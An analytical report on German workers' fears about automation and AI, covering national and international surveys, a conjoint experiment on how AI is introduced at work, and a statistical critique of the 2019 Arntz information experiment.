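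In the AI Monitor, by contrast, people with better knowledge of AI were more afraid of losing their jobs. TU Darmstadt's press release on the survey, *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026), describes knowledge as the factor most strongly associated with this fear. Whether people's work results in digital output also mattered, but their industry was not decisive. Buxmann, who led the study, said that generative AI affects lawyers and software developers, for example, far more than nurses or tradespeople.

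What the survey counted as knowledge is less clear. The German release, TU Darmstadt's *Wer KI versteht, hat mehr Angst vor Jobverlust* (2026), calls the factor "KI-Affinität" (affinity with AI) and explains it as how well people understand AI and what it can do. In everyday German, "Affinität" is closer to interest in something, or ease with it, than to tested knowledge. If respondents rated themselves, confident people would count as knowledgeable, and Arntz and colleagues' objection would apply here too.

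The type of job could explain the result even if knowledge of AI has no effect on fear. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 percent of people with digital work fear for their jobs and 15 percent of everyone else do, however much they know about AI. If 80 percent of people who know AI well do digital work, but only 40 percent of other people do, then 43 percent of those who know AI well will fear for their jobs, compared with 29 percent of the others.

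Ruling out exposure as the explanation would require comparing people who do the same kind of work but differ in their knowledge of AI. Knowledge was the strongest factor, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because exposure should have been stronger if it explained everything. But whether someone's output is digital is only a rough measure of exposure. A programmer who writes routine code and one who designs safety systems both produce digital output, though AI threatens them to different degrees. Differences in exposure that this measure misses could show up as an effect of knowledge. Worried people may also read more about AI, so that fear leads to knowledge.

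People who use AI a lot are more positive about it in other respects. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2026), in *Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz. Die KI-Nutzung unter Erwerbstätigen*, found that frequent users rated their own AI skills higher, felt better about AI at work and expected it to improve working conditions. They also reacted less negatively when an employer introduced it. This is compatible with the Darmstadt result, since a translator may enjoy working with AI, find that it makes the work easier, and still expect to lose the job to it.

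Exposure probably explains a good part of the link between knowledge and fear, though knowledge may also add to fear by showing people what AI can already do. Either way, ignorance does not explain well why German workers fear for their own jobs in 2026. It may still explain why they worry about the country, though mistrust also contributes to that worry.

Training may not reassure people, because a worker who learns to use AI well may become both harder to replace and more worried. Only 15 percent of the Darmstadt respondents had taken part in any AI training, and Buxmann wants employers and politicians to offer more. He also argues that generative AI will probably create far fewer jobs than it removes, and that people deserve honest answers.

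### What employees want from AI at work

In a May 2026 experiment, Lünich, Keller and colleagues asked about 2,800 German employees to choose between AI systems that differed in how they would affect the employees' work (*Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026).

The method, a conjoint experiment, comes from market research. Respondents see descriptions of made-up products, usually two at a time, and choose the one they prefer. The researchers vary the features at random, so one AI system might be voluntary, save time and need a short course, while another is mandatory, saves time and needs no training. This makes voluntary and mandatory systems alike, on average, in all other respects, so if employees choose the voluntary ones more often, the freedom to decide must be the reason.

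For example, if respondents chose voluntary systems 60 percent of the time and mandatory ones 38 percent of the time (these figures are invented), the effect of making use voluntary would be 22 percentage points. Researchers calculate this difference for every feature and compare the results. This is more informative than asking people what matters to them, because choosing makes them give up one thing to get another, while most people will agree that everything on a list is important.

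Whether use was voluntary had the strongest influence on employees' choices, and they clearly rejected mandatory use. Workload and training came next. Employees preferred systems that reduced their work, or at least didn't add to it, and short, practical training. The quality of the AI's output, the AI's effect on social contact and the monitoring of how employees used it mattered less. Employees could therefore prefer a voluntary system to a mandatory one with better output.

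So whether employees welcome an AI system depends heavily on how their employer introduces it. The evidence for this is stronger than the regressions, because random variation rules out explanations such as anxious people ending up with the mandatory systems. This effect may also help explain why attitudes to AI seem inconsistent. When asked in a poll whether AI at work is good or bad, some people probably imagine a tool they can use when they like, and others a system their manager imposes.

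Employees in the experiment chose systems in a questionnaire, where their choices had no consequences, and they might behave differently if refusing a system annoyed their manager. A feature also affects choices more when its versions differ more, and voluntary and compulsory use differ about as much as possible. The features that Lünich and colleagues report don't include the risk of job loss, so it is unknown how much freedom employees would give up for a job guarantee. Some may have valued voluntary use because it lets them keep tasks that they would otherwise lose.

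The ranking also differs from what German law protects most strongly. Works councils must agree to systems that can monitor staff, but monitoring influenced employees' choices less than voluntary use did. Employees may care less about monitoring because they already have that protection.

Marcinkowski, Anicker and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitor Digital Working Society* that AI use in German workplaces was growing and mostly voluntary, and that workers were critical of its effects on data protection, social contact and their say in decisions. According to ZEW's *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (2025), more than half of employees already used AI at work, most of them informally. Current opinions therefore come largely from people who could choose whether to use AI. If employers begin to require it, these surveys will be a poor guide to how workers react.

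## How Germany compares with other countries

The closest comparison of attitudes to automation in Germany and elsewhere is the 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, in which YouGov gave Germans and Americans the same questionnaire. Newer polls cover more countries and ask about AI, but they give less detail on Germany.

### Germans and Americans in 2019

The main results for Germany and the United States were almost the same. In both countries, more than half of respondents expected digital technologies to raise unemployment nationwide, a little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about their own jobs, and well under 20 percent expected to earn less or saw themselves as losers of digitalisation.

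Arntz and colleagues found no significant difference in personal concern between Germans and Americans, but they could have missed it if Germans were 3 or 4 points less concerned. The American control group probably had about 770 members, a quarter of the US sample, and the German one was smaller, so the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points.

The countries differed more in how spread out their answers were. Fewer Americans than Germans took a moderate view of automation's effect on unemployment, and more chose answers towards the two ends of the scale. Americans were also more polarised on overall prosperity and on whether technology replaces human workers.

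Americans also expected much more harm to people with little schooling. About 50 percent thought workers without a high-school diploma would suffer substantially, compared with about 30 percent of Germans. For workers with a diploma, the shares were almost 20 percent in the US and 4 percent in Germany. Large majorities in both countries expected unequal effects, so Americans and Germans differed mainly in how badly they expected the losers to fare.

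Political ideology explains part of the American polarisation. Among people with similar backgrounds and jobs, Americans on the left scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on general concern than Americans on the right, and 0.5 higher on distributional concern. In the United States, but not in Germany, ideology and trust in government also predicted how much people feared for their own jobs.

In Germany, views of automation differed by trust in the government rather than by ideology. Arntz and colleagues suggest that where such political beliefs matter, they may affect what information people come across or how they interpret it. The researchers could not predict whether this would make Americans harder or easier to persuade. In their experiment, Americans responded somewhat more strongly to new information than Germans did.

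Average personal concern is similar in Germany and the US, but the patterns of worry differ. In the US, people in poorer households were much more worried than people in richer ones, and people whose job requirements were changing were also more worried. In Germany, household income mattered less and schooling mattered more. This may have to do with the German labour market, where many occupations require a specific qualification, so workers without one have fewer jobs open to them.

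### Nine Western countries in 2025

The most useful comparison for the period since ChatGPT's release is YouGov's August 2025 poll, *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*. It compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the US with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

In all nine countries, the most common view was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. This view was held by 45 to 66 percent of people, with the highest shares in Britain and Australia. Only 6 to 14 percent expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. As in 2019, people worried far less about themselves. Among those in work, 16 to 27 percent were worried about AI's effect on their current job, and 3 to 9 percent were very worried.

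The two groups of countries differed more clearly when YouGov asked about AI as a whole and about people's future careers. The table shows the lowest and highest national percentages in each group.

| Answer | English-speaking countries | Western European countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36 | 14–27 |
| Worried about AI's effect on own future career | 33–36 | 21–28 |
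| The same, people aged 18 to 29 | 40–49 | 23–38 |

There was no such divide on current jobs, where the English-speaking countries were spread across the ranking. This agrees with the 2019 survey, in which Germans and Americans were about equally worried about losing their jobs within five years. The 2025 gap was about careers over a longer period, which the 2019 question did not cover.

*AI in Germany*, an article on the trade website Ecommerce Germany, gives German figures that appear to come from this poll. By these figures, German workers were among the least worried in the nine countries. Seventy-eight percent were not worried about their current job, compared with a range of 67 to 80 percent across the nine countries. Twenty-two percent feared for their future job, one point above the lowest figure in the table.

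A second YouGov poll makes that conclusion doubtful. YouGov surveyed 2,175 eligible voters in Germany in the same month for the German news agency dpa. According to *Third of German residents fear losing job to AI, dpa survey reveals*, a report by North Macedonia's news agency MIA, 34 percent were concerned about their jobs because of AI and 62 percent were not. At 34 percent, Germany would rank with the English-speaking countries in the table instead of among the least concerned.

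The pollster, the country and the month were the same, so the 12-point gap must come mostly from the wording or from who answered. The gap is almost as wide as the range across the nine countries in the table's second row (21 to 36 percent). A difference of a few points between Germany and another country therefore means very little unless both polls used the same question.

American surveys show how much wording can matter within one country. In a 2017 Gallup poll, listed in the IMF working paper *Automation, Skills and the Future of Work* (Mulas-Granados, Varghese and colleagues, 2019), 13 percent of US workers thought it likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years, and 26 percent thought so for twenty years. Two years later, YouGov found that twice the five-year share were concerned about this happening within five years. Some opinions may have changed, but much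 of the difference probably arose because Gallup asked what was likely and YouGov asked about concern.

### Germany in the larger international surveys

The largest surveys cover dozens of countries but sample all adults, so they are less informative about workers. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), by the American polling institute Pew Research Center, covers 25 countries and draws on 28,333 interviews conducted outside the US between January and April 2025. Pew interviewed people by phone in Germany and most other rich countries, and in person in many poorer ones. Concern was highest in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Germany was not in this group. South Korea had the smallest share, at 16 percent.

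*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published on 17 September, reports results for 37 countries from Pew's newest international survey. The technology news site TechSpot lists the main figures in *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In the median country, 46 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9 percent expected more, 13 percent expected little difference and 25 percent were not sure. In the US, 71 percent expected fewer jobs. Only South Korea and Australia had higher shares, at 76 percent each, so no European country in the survey was more pessimistic than the US.

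People in richer countries were generally more pessimistic, partly because people in poorer countries more often had no opinion. In the US, Pew Research Center found that 71 percent expected fewer jobs and only 14 percent were not sure. In the median country, 46 percent expected fewer jobs. Among people who gave a definite answer, the shares were about 83 percent in the US (71 out of 86) and 68 percent in the median country (46 out of 46 + 13 + 9), which narrows the gap from 25 points to about 15. This is rough, because the median for each answer can come from a different country.

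The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of research institutes that puts the same questions to people in many countries, has the most careful design. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed ISSP answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including Germany. Respondents said how worried they were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. On average, about 60 percent were very or somewhat worried, with national figures from about 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines. The US figure was 68 percent.

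Bautista and colleagues place Finland and Lithuania at the low end and the Philippines, Greece and the US towards the high end. They do not mention Germany in either group, which suggests that it is somewhere in the middle. They also warn against treating small differences among the middle countries as a ranking. One reason for caution is that the institutes collected the data between late 2022 and early 2026, while generative AI went from a novelty to an everyday tool. People interviewed early may have been calmer than they would have been two years later.

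In an analysis of three questions, on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's answers. The rest was among people living in the same country. Knowing that someone is German is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are.

Even if only 6 percent of the variance lies between countries, the share of people who are worried could differ by 20 percentage points from one country to another. Models of yes-or-no answers use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and fix the variance among individuals at about 3.29 on that scale. If the variance between countries is v, its share of the total is v/(v + 3.29), so a share of 6 percent gives a v of about 0.21, or a standard deviation of about 0.46. If 60 percent are worried in a typical country, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds are 0.41. Moving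 one standard deviation up or down from there and converting back gives 70 and 49 percent, and about two thirds of countries would fall between those figures.

Germans look more pessimistic when asked about society as a whole. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll about whether AI would make society better or worse. The US and Canada had the highest net share of negative views, followed by France, the UK and Germany. People in developing countries were much more positive, so Germans appear pessimistic by world standards but not compared with other rich countries.

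In October, German media reported on an international survey of employees. According to *Deutschland bei KI-Agenten weltweit in der Spitzengruppe* (2026), almost half of employees in Germany already use AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks on their own, and employees are increasingly worried about their own jobs. The RTL headline that every second office worker fears for their job is based on the same survey. Germany ranks among the world leaders in the use of agents, but this ranking doesn't show that German office workers are more afraid than others.

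The share of office workers who are afraid of automation has probably risen, and not only in Germany. Mulas-Granados and colleagues also list a 2018 survey by the software company Fuze of 6,600 office and other knowledge workers in Germany, the US, Britain and several other countries. Sixty-six percent were not worried about automation, so at most about a third were. Half of German office workers were afraid in 2026, which would be a considerable increase, although the questions differed.

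### Are Germans unusually anxious or unusually relaxed?

None of this evidence suggests that Germans are unusually anxious about automation. In 2019, they were about as worried as Americans, and in surveys since ChatGPT's release, other rich countries have been the most worried, usually the English-speaking ones, Greece or South Korea.

The evidence that Germans are unusually relaxed about automation is weak. It comes mainly from the nine-country YouGov poll, and the dpa poll from the same month contradicts it. In 2019, Germans were not measurably calmer than Americans about their own jobs, and in GZERO's report Germany was among the more negative countries about AI's effect on society. Germans are probably somewhat less worried about their future careers than people in English-speaking countries, but otherwise their views are fairly typical of a rich country.

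Young Germans may differ even less from their peers abroad. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Pew found 55 percent of young Americans more concerned than excited, and that the European Commission found the same fear among younger European workers. In YouGov's poll, though, young Western Europeans were less worried about their careers than young people in the English-speaking countries.

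### What could explain the differences between countries

Job protection is the most obvious possible explanation, since German law makes dismissals much harder than American law does. The best evidence for it comes from Mulas-Granados and colleagues, who used a May 2018 survey by the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, of 11,000 workers in 11 countries: Germany, four other European countries, the US, Japan, China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. The survey deliberately left out highly educated workers. Respondents rated how much new workplace technology such as automation and AI would affect their own future, and said whether the effect would be good or bad.

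On average, these workers expected technology to have a slightly positive effect. They ranked it in the middle of 15 forces that might shape their future, behind changing customer needs and rising skill requirements. Workers in countries with stronger labour protection had more positive views, and workers in countries with more industrial robots had more negative ones. Workers who were older or poorer, or whose employment had been unstable, were also more negative.

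The result on labour protection is weaker than the sample size suggests. All the German workers live under the same dismissal law, so a comparison of laws covers only 11 countries, however many people answered. The countries also differ in many other ways. Workers in the emerging economies were more optimistic than those in rich countries, and some emerging economies, such as India and Indonesia, have strict dismissal rules on paper. If the regressions did not fully separate the effects of labour protection and fast economic growth, they would attribute some of the optimism that comes from growth to labour protection.

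The German and American figures also fit poorly with the theory that legal protection against dismissal makes workers less afraid. Arntz and colleagues found no significant difference between Germans and Americans in fear of losing their job within five years. In YouGov's 2025 poll, the English-speaking countries stood out on future careers but not on current jobs, which are what dismissal law protects. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, yet Danes were among the most positive about AI, with 42 percent expecting more benefits than drawbacks.

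Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and substantial retraining. This may mean that helping people find their next job reassures them more than protecting their current one, but evidence from one country can't establish that. The IMF paper found that workers with a positive view of automation were more likely to say they would need retraining. These workers may be more willing to adapt, so the finding does not establish that a good training system makes people optimistic.

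There is even less evidence that worker representation explains differences in worry. Dauth and colleagues found a link between strong unions and less displacement, but that finding is about jobs, and workers may not know about it. The natural test would be to compare the fears of German workers who have a works council with those of similar workers who don't. This would also avoid relying on only a handful of countries.

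Exposure to automation may increase workers' fear of it, while job protection reduces that fear. Germany has far more industrial robots per worker than the US, and the IMF paper links robots to negative views. Arntz and colleagues may therefore have found similar levels of fear in the two countries because German workers faced more automation but also had more job protection. This explanation fits both results, but it is hard to disprove with only two countries because many combinations of the two effects could produce equal averages.

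Exposure would also help explain why rich countries are gloomier about AI, since generative AI mostly does office work and office jobs make up a larger share of employment in those countries. The pattern in Pew's 2026 survey fits this, and TechSpot offers a similar explanation. Still, rich countries also have more news coverage of AI and more people with a definite opinion about it, and people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses.

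The state of the economy affects the answers too. Mulas-Granados and colleagues note that in most of the ten countries in a 2018 Pew survey, which did not include Germany, people who thought their economy was doing badly were more pessimistic about losing jobs to technology. Germany's economy was in better shape in early 2019 than in 2025, so a rise in worry between those years need not be due to AI.

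A country's general optimism about technology only partly explains its views on jobs. In YouGov's poll, Spaniards were the most positive about AI overall and among the least negative about its effect on job security, while Britons were negative about both. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey and among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery in the ISSP data. But they tied for the most pessimistic about jobs in 2026. They seem to like the technology while expecting it to take their jobs, as many Germans do.

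Germans are unusually positive about some uses of AI. In YouGov's nine-country survey, the share of Germans who saw a positive effect so far exceeded the share who saw a negative one by 43 percentage points for transport and 39 for fighting crime. No other country had a gap above 26 points for transport or 14 for crime. Yet the most common expectation in all nine countries was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, so enthusiasm for these uses does not seem to make people optimistic about employment.

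Translation could account for some of the 2019 gap over less educated workers. An American without a high-school diploma has left school with no certificate and often has poor prospects. The German school system has no exact equivalent. Many Germans leave school after nine or ten years with a lower certificate, complete an apprenticeship and become skilled electricians or mechanics. If German respondents had these workers in mind, they had good reason to expect less harm, and the difference between 50 and 30 percent would partly reflect two different groups of workers. The gap could also be genuine, because vocational training may protect people. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

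The last possibility is that people in some countries are more inclined to choose the strongest answers on a scale. This could affect the comparison of 50 and 30 percent, because both figures count only people who expected substantial suffering. Only about half of the Germans who expected harm to workers without a diploma chose the strongest answer, and Americans with the same opinion might have chosen it more readily.

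However, this habit is unlikely to explain all of the American polarisation. If Americans preferred extreme answers on every subject, their answers about their own jobs should also have been more extreme than the Germans', but they were quite similar. The habit also would not explain why Americans on the left and the right gave such different answers about inequality. Pollsters can reduce the problem by combining "very worried" and "somewhat worried", as Bautista and colleagues did, but they can then no longer distinguish mild from serious fear.

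## Telling people that automation has not reduced total employment

If German workers worry about automation's effect on the country because they have heard only the arguments for worrying, then hearing the evidence against should reassure them. Arntz and colleagues tested this in their 2019 survey by showing some respondents a research finding before asking for their views.

### How the experiment worked

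Respondents first answered questions about their background, work history and politics. They then read a definition of digitalisation and rated on a seven-point scale whether digital technologies would lower or raise the value of human labour in the future. Arntz and colleagues call those who expected a fall pessimists, those who expected a rise optimists, and those who chose the midpoint neutrals. Pessimists outnumbered optimists. Respondents gave these ratings before reading any message, so the ratings reflect their prior beliefs.

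The researchers then assigned everyone at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What respondents read | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 536 | 779 |
| No-loss message | Total work has not fallen | 523 | 763 |
| Skills message | Skilled workers have displaced less skilled ones | 510 | 758 |
| Reordered survey | Nothing, but policy questions came before automation questions | 512 | 766 |

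Random assignment should make the groups alike on average. To check this, Arntz and colleagues tried to predict people's groups from their age, schooling, politics and other characteristics, and did no better than chance.

Both messages drew on Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at work* (2018), a study of industrial robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Their plain-language summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), describes data on 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing but also including agriculture and utilities. They compared industries that had added many robots with those that had added few.

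A boom can increase both robots and jobs, so Graetz and Michaels relied on two features of American industries in 1980, long before most of the robots arrived. These were the share of working hours in occupations that robots could later replace and the amount of reaching and handling in the work. Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual productivity growth and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they reduced low-skilled workers' share of it.

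The no-loss message told respondents that digital technologies do "not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because they can make firms more competitive. It added that hours worked had stayed the same despite growing use of digital technologies. The skills message said that the effects could depend on workers' education and that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. Both messages included the full reference to the study.

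Arntz and colleagues expected the message about total employment to have more effect than the message about skills, because most people believed that automation had reduced total employment, while the skills message mainly confirmed what they already thought.

Everyone then answered twelve questions about automation, four each on the country, their own situation and the effects on different groups of workers. Next came fifteen policy questions, which the researchers combined into four scores: redistribution, measures against poverty, unemployment benefits, and active help such as training and job-search support. Respondents also said whether they would take part in training and whether, if they lost their job, they would accept lower pay or change occupation.

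Finally, all respondents entered a draw for 1,000 dollars or euros, and had to decide in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to charities for digital education, food banks or children from poorer families. This tested whether the messages changed what people did as well as what they told a pollster. It was a fairly weak test, because a promise to give away a prize that one will probably never win costs little. More than three quarters of the Germans promised to donate something, and the average pledge was 37 percent of the prize.

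The fourth group answered the policy questions first, to test whether raising the subject of automation changes people's policy views. Their answers were much the same as the control group's, except that they were more willing to accept lower pay if they became unemployed.

### What the two messages changed

The table shows the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one measured among Germans and Americans combined. Small values are evidence that the message worked. If the message had no effect and answers to the twelve questions were independent of one another, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one result passed the usual 5 percent test. The adjusted figures correct for the number of questions.

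| Belief | No-loss message | No-loss, adjusted | Skills message | Skills, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment will rise | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.823 |
| Technology replaces human workers | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.820 | 0.972 |
| Overall prosperity will fall | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.698 | 0.974 |
| I may become unemployed | 0.226 | 0.630 | 0.539 | 0.991 |
| My pay will fall | 0.162 | 0.612 | 0.128 | 0.703 |
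| Social groups will fare differently | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.245 | 0.873 |
| Workers without a high-school diploma will suffer | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.682 | 0.995 |
| Workers with a high-school diploma will suffer | 0.011 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.120 |
| Graduates will suffer | 0.182 | 0.605 | 0.084 | 0.587 |

People who read that automation has not reduced total employment were clearly less likely to expect higher unemployment and less likely to think that technology mainly replaces human workers. Both beliefs shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations.

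Suppose that people's underlying concern about unemployment follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold tells the pollster that unemployment will rise. If 55 percent say so, the threshold is 0.126 standard deviations below the average. The message lowers everyone's concern by 0.15 standard deviations, which leaves the threshold 0.024 above the new average. The share who say unemployment will rise would then fall to 49 percent.

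This change is real, but most of the worry remains. It is less than half the 0.34 gap in general concern between Germans who mistrusted the government and those with moderate trust. The average includes people who skipped the text, because the researchers could not tell who had read it. If a fifth of the group had skipped it, the effect on those who read it would have been about 0.19.

Workers' concern about their own jobs barely changed. The p-value of 0.226 implies a reduction of around 0.05 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with effects from a reduction of 0.12 to an increase of 0.03. The share of workers worried about their own job would fall from 26 percent to about 25 percent, or to 22 percent with the largest reduction in that range.

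Workers have little reason to feel safer when they read that total employment is stable, because their own occupation can shrink while the total stays the same. General and personal concern were also almost unrelated, so one would expect a fall of 0.15 in general concern to go with a fall of only about 0.015 in personal concern, which is too small for a survey of this size to detect.

The skills message had little effect, as Arntz and colleagues had predicted. It somewhat reduced concern about workers with a high-school diploma and about graduates, but neither effect was statistically significant after the adjustment. It did not increase concern about workers without a diploma, because most respondents already expected that group to suffer.

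### Prior beliefs and policy views

Telling people that automation has not reduced total employment made pessimists and neutrals less concerned about unemployment. It did not reduce this concern among optimists, who had probably expected such a message. Optimists did find digitalisation more desirable, though, and worried less about skilled workers and graduates.

Average views on policy, willingness to train or change jobs, and donations did not change significantly. Across the whole survey, people who were one standard deviation more concerned about national unemployment scored only 0.05 to 0.09 higher on the four policy scores, after adjusting for politics, income and other characteristics. Even if concern caused all of that difference, reducing concern by 0.15 standard deviations would change policy views by about 0.01, which is far too little to measure with about 1,300 people in each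 group. The lack of an average effect therefore doesn't show that beliefs about automation are irrelevant to politics.

The averages also combine opposite reactions. After reading the no-loss message, optimists wanted less government intervention, neutrals wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their views. Arntz and colleagues speculate that people who are less worried may see less need for help, while people who had thought the problem hopeless may begin to think that policy could solve it. This explanation doesn't fit the pattern very well, because one would expect pessimists to be the people who had lost hope, and their policy views stayed the same.

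The evidence for these differences is also weak. Chance alone would produce a reaction as large as the optimists' about 4 percent of the time, and one as large as the neutrals' about 10 percent of the time. The appendix gives identical figures for neutrals and pessimists in all eight tests, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the correct result for at least one of the two groups is unknown.

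ZEW concluded from the opposing reactions of optimists and neutrals that general information campaigns are probably not a good way to build political consensus. That seems right, although the small size of the effects is a better reason for it.

### The result for Germans alone

Telling people that automation has not reduced total employment changed beliefs mainly among Americans. Arntz and colleagues report that the general pattern was visible in both countries, but that US respondents accounted for many of the shifts. They also tested all twelve beliefs together. If the message had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur by chance 1 percent of the time for Americans and 49 percent of the time for Germans, so there is no reliable evidence that the message changed German views.

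Germans may still have responded to this information, because the German groups were small enough that the survey could easily have missed an effect. With 536 Germans in the control group and 523 in the no-loss group, the typical error in the difference between the groups is √(1/536 + 1/523), or about 0.061 standard deviations. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is at least 1.96 times that error, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

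If the message really reduced German concern by 0.15, the survey would have about a 68 percent chance of detecting the effect. Estimates from repeated surveys would scatter around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.061, and only those above 0.12 would be statistically significant. For the two countries together, with 1,315 and 1,286 people in the groups, the chance of detecting an effect of the same size would be 97 percent.

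| Sample | Control | No-loss group | Typical error | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 536 | 523 | 0.061 | 68% |
| United States | 779 | 763 | 0.051 | 84% |
| Both | 1,315 | 1,286 | 0.039 | 97% |

Arntz and colleagues give a single figure of 75 percent for the country samples, which is between the German and American results here. Survey weights make all these chances slightly lower in practice.

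The true German effect may well have been smaller than 0.15, since 0.15 was the average for the two countries and the Americans seem to have reacted more. For example, effects of 0.20 in the US and 0.08 in Germany would average about 0.15. A survey with these group sizes would miss an effect of 0.08 about three times in four. An effect of that size would cut the share of Germans expecting higher unemployment from 55 to 52 percent.

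It is equally hard to establish that the two countries differ. In the same example, the gap of 0.12 between them would have a typical error of 0.08, so the survey would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Arntz and colleagues found a significant difference for the belief that technology replaces human workers, but not for most other beliefs. Whether Americans really reacted more is uncertain, but the explanation they suggest is plausible: many Americans had previously come across only one side of the debate, possibly because of their politics.

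German beliefs reacted to the skills message, although it had little effect in the two countries combined. A joint test of all twelve questions gave a p-value of 0.01 for the Germans and 0.86 for the Americans. This is the reverse of the pattern for the no-loss message, and Arntz and colleagues do not discuss it in their main text. Chance could still explain the result, because they ran 64 such tests across countries, prior beliefs, levels of education and types of outcome. Seven had p-values below 0.05, and about three would do so by chance even if neither message had any effect.

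The best available estimate is that telling Germans that automation has not reduced total employment lowered their concern about national unemployment by between zero and 0.15 standard deviations. The 0.15 figure combines Germans and Americans, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about Germans alone.

### Did respondents simply say what the researchers wanted?

People who have just read that automation has not reduced total employment can guess which answers the researchers hope for. Some may adjust their answers out of politeness without changing their minds, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect.

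Arntz and colleagues argue that such politeness would not have made optimists, neutrals and pessimists react differently. But it could have produced much the same pattern on the unemployment question, because optimists were already giving the "right" answer and had little room to move.

They also cite research on whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. In online experiments with more than 12,000 people, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, even when they paid participants to answer accordingly. That is better evidence, though the experiments covered other topics.

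The results offer some evidence that respondents were not simply trying to please the researchers. Respondents trying to please would probably also have become more optimistic about prosperity and their own jobs, but the no-loss message had no measurable effect on either. The skills message was a similar text with the same academic reference, and it did not significantly change readers' expectations about unemployment. The content of the no-loss message therefore seems to have mattered, rather than just reading about research. Among the people who rated the messages at the end, 87 percent found them trustworthy and 82 percent found them helpful.

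Still, the researchers asked their questions only minutes after the message. A person may accept a claim and apply it to the next question without really changing their mind. Only later interviews can show whether the effect lasts.

### Was the message accurate?

The no-loss message claimed more than the study it cited had shown. Graetz and Michaels found that robots had no statistically significant effect on total hours, but their data may have failed to detect a real effect, so the finding doesn't establish that hours "remained the same". They also studied industrial robots, whereas the message referred to digital technologies in general. Arntz and colleagues reply that the study was only an example supporting a broader statement, that no comparable study of all digital technologies existed in 2019, and that the narrower topic could only have weakened the message. The reference included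 the study's title, which showed that it was about robots, so attentive respondents may have discounted the message. The survey did not measure how many did.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) found that robots had reduced employment in American labour markets. Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) contrast such findings with those of Dauth and colleagues for Germany, where jobs in other sectors made up for the losses in factories. The message that automation has not reduced total employment was therefore closer to the best evidence for Germany than for the United States, although it seems to have persuaded more Americans than Germans.

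Arntz and colleagues knew about this disagreement. They explain that neither the American nor the German study had completed peer review when the survey ran, and that neither covered both countries. In the early version of the paper, they also acknowledge that the literature is not settled, so they chose the phrase "not necessarily". They consider the no-loss message in line with most studies, citing a 2022 review by Philippe Aghion and colleagues which found that automation raises demand for labour in the firms and industries that adopt it.

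Contrary studies cast some doubt on the conclusion that the public was too pessimistic, but the experiment can still test whether people respond to research, even if that research is disputed. Arntz and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that people had been hearing a one-sided, negative story. But they tested only a reassuring message about total employment. If a gloomy message had moved people just as far in the other direction, that would suggest many respondents did not hold their opinions firmly, whether those opinions were optimistic or pessimistic.

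Later research has cast further doubt on the skills message. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, re-analysed Graetz and Michaels's data and found that the original results depended on comparing industries that used many robots with industries that used almost none. Between 1993 and 2007, manufacturing industries added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours worked, compared with 0.084 in industries outside manufacturing, such as construction and education.

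Graetz and Michaels also ranked industries by how many robots they added, instead of using the raw numbers. Ranking makes the step from the 5th percentile to the median look as large as the step from the median to the 95th, but the lower step was 0.087 robots per million hours and the upper one was 7.823, almost 90 times as many.

When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, the fall in the low-skilled share of hours shrank from 5.7 to 0.4 in the simplest comparison and was no longer significant. The productivity gain also nearly disappeared. It returned when they accounted for the age and sex of the workforce, but the effect on low-skilled workers did not. In data for 2008 to 2015, they did not find any significant effects of robots.

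These results undermine the claim that robots displaced less qualified workers. They bear less directly on the message that automation has not reduced total employment, since Bekhtiar and colleagues focused on productivity, prices, wages and skills. But the message's explanation of why employment need not fall depends on firms becoming more productive and cutting prices. If the productivity gains are uncertain, total employment might still have held up, but for some other reason.

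### Would the reassurance still hold in 2026?

The more cautious claim in the no-loss message, that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, is as true in 2026 as it was in 2019. But the evidence given for it now poorly matches people's worries, because a study of robots between 1993 and 2007 has little to do with software that drafts contracts and writes code. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 version of their paper, noting that the effects of tools such as ChatGPT were still largely unknown.

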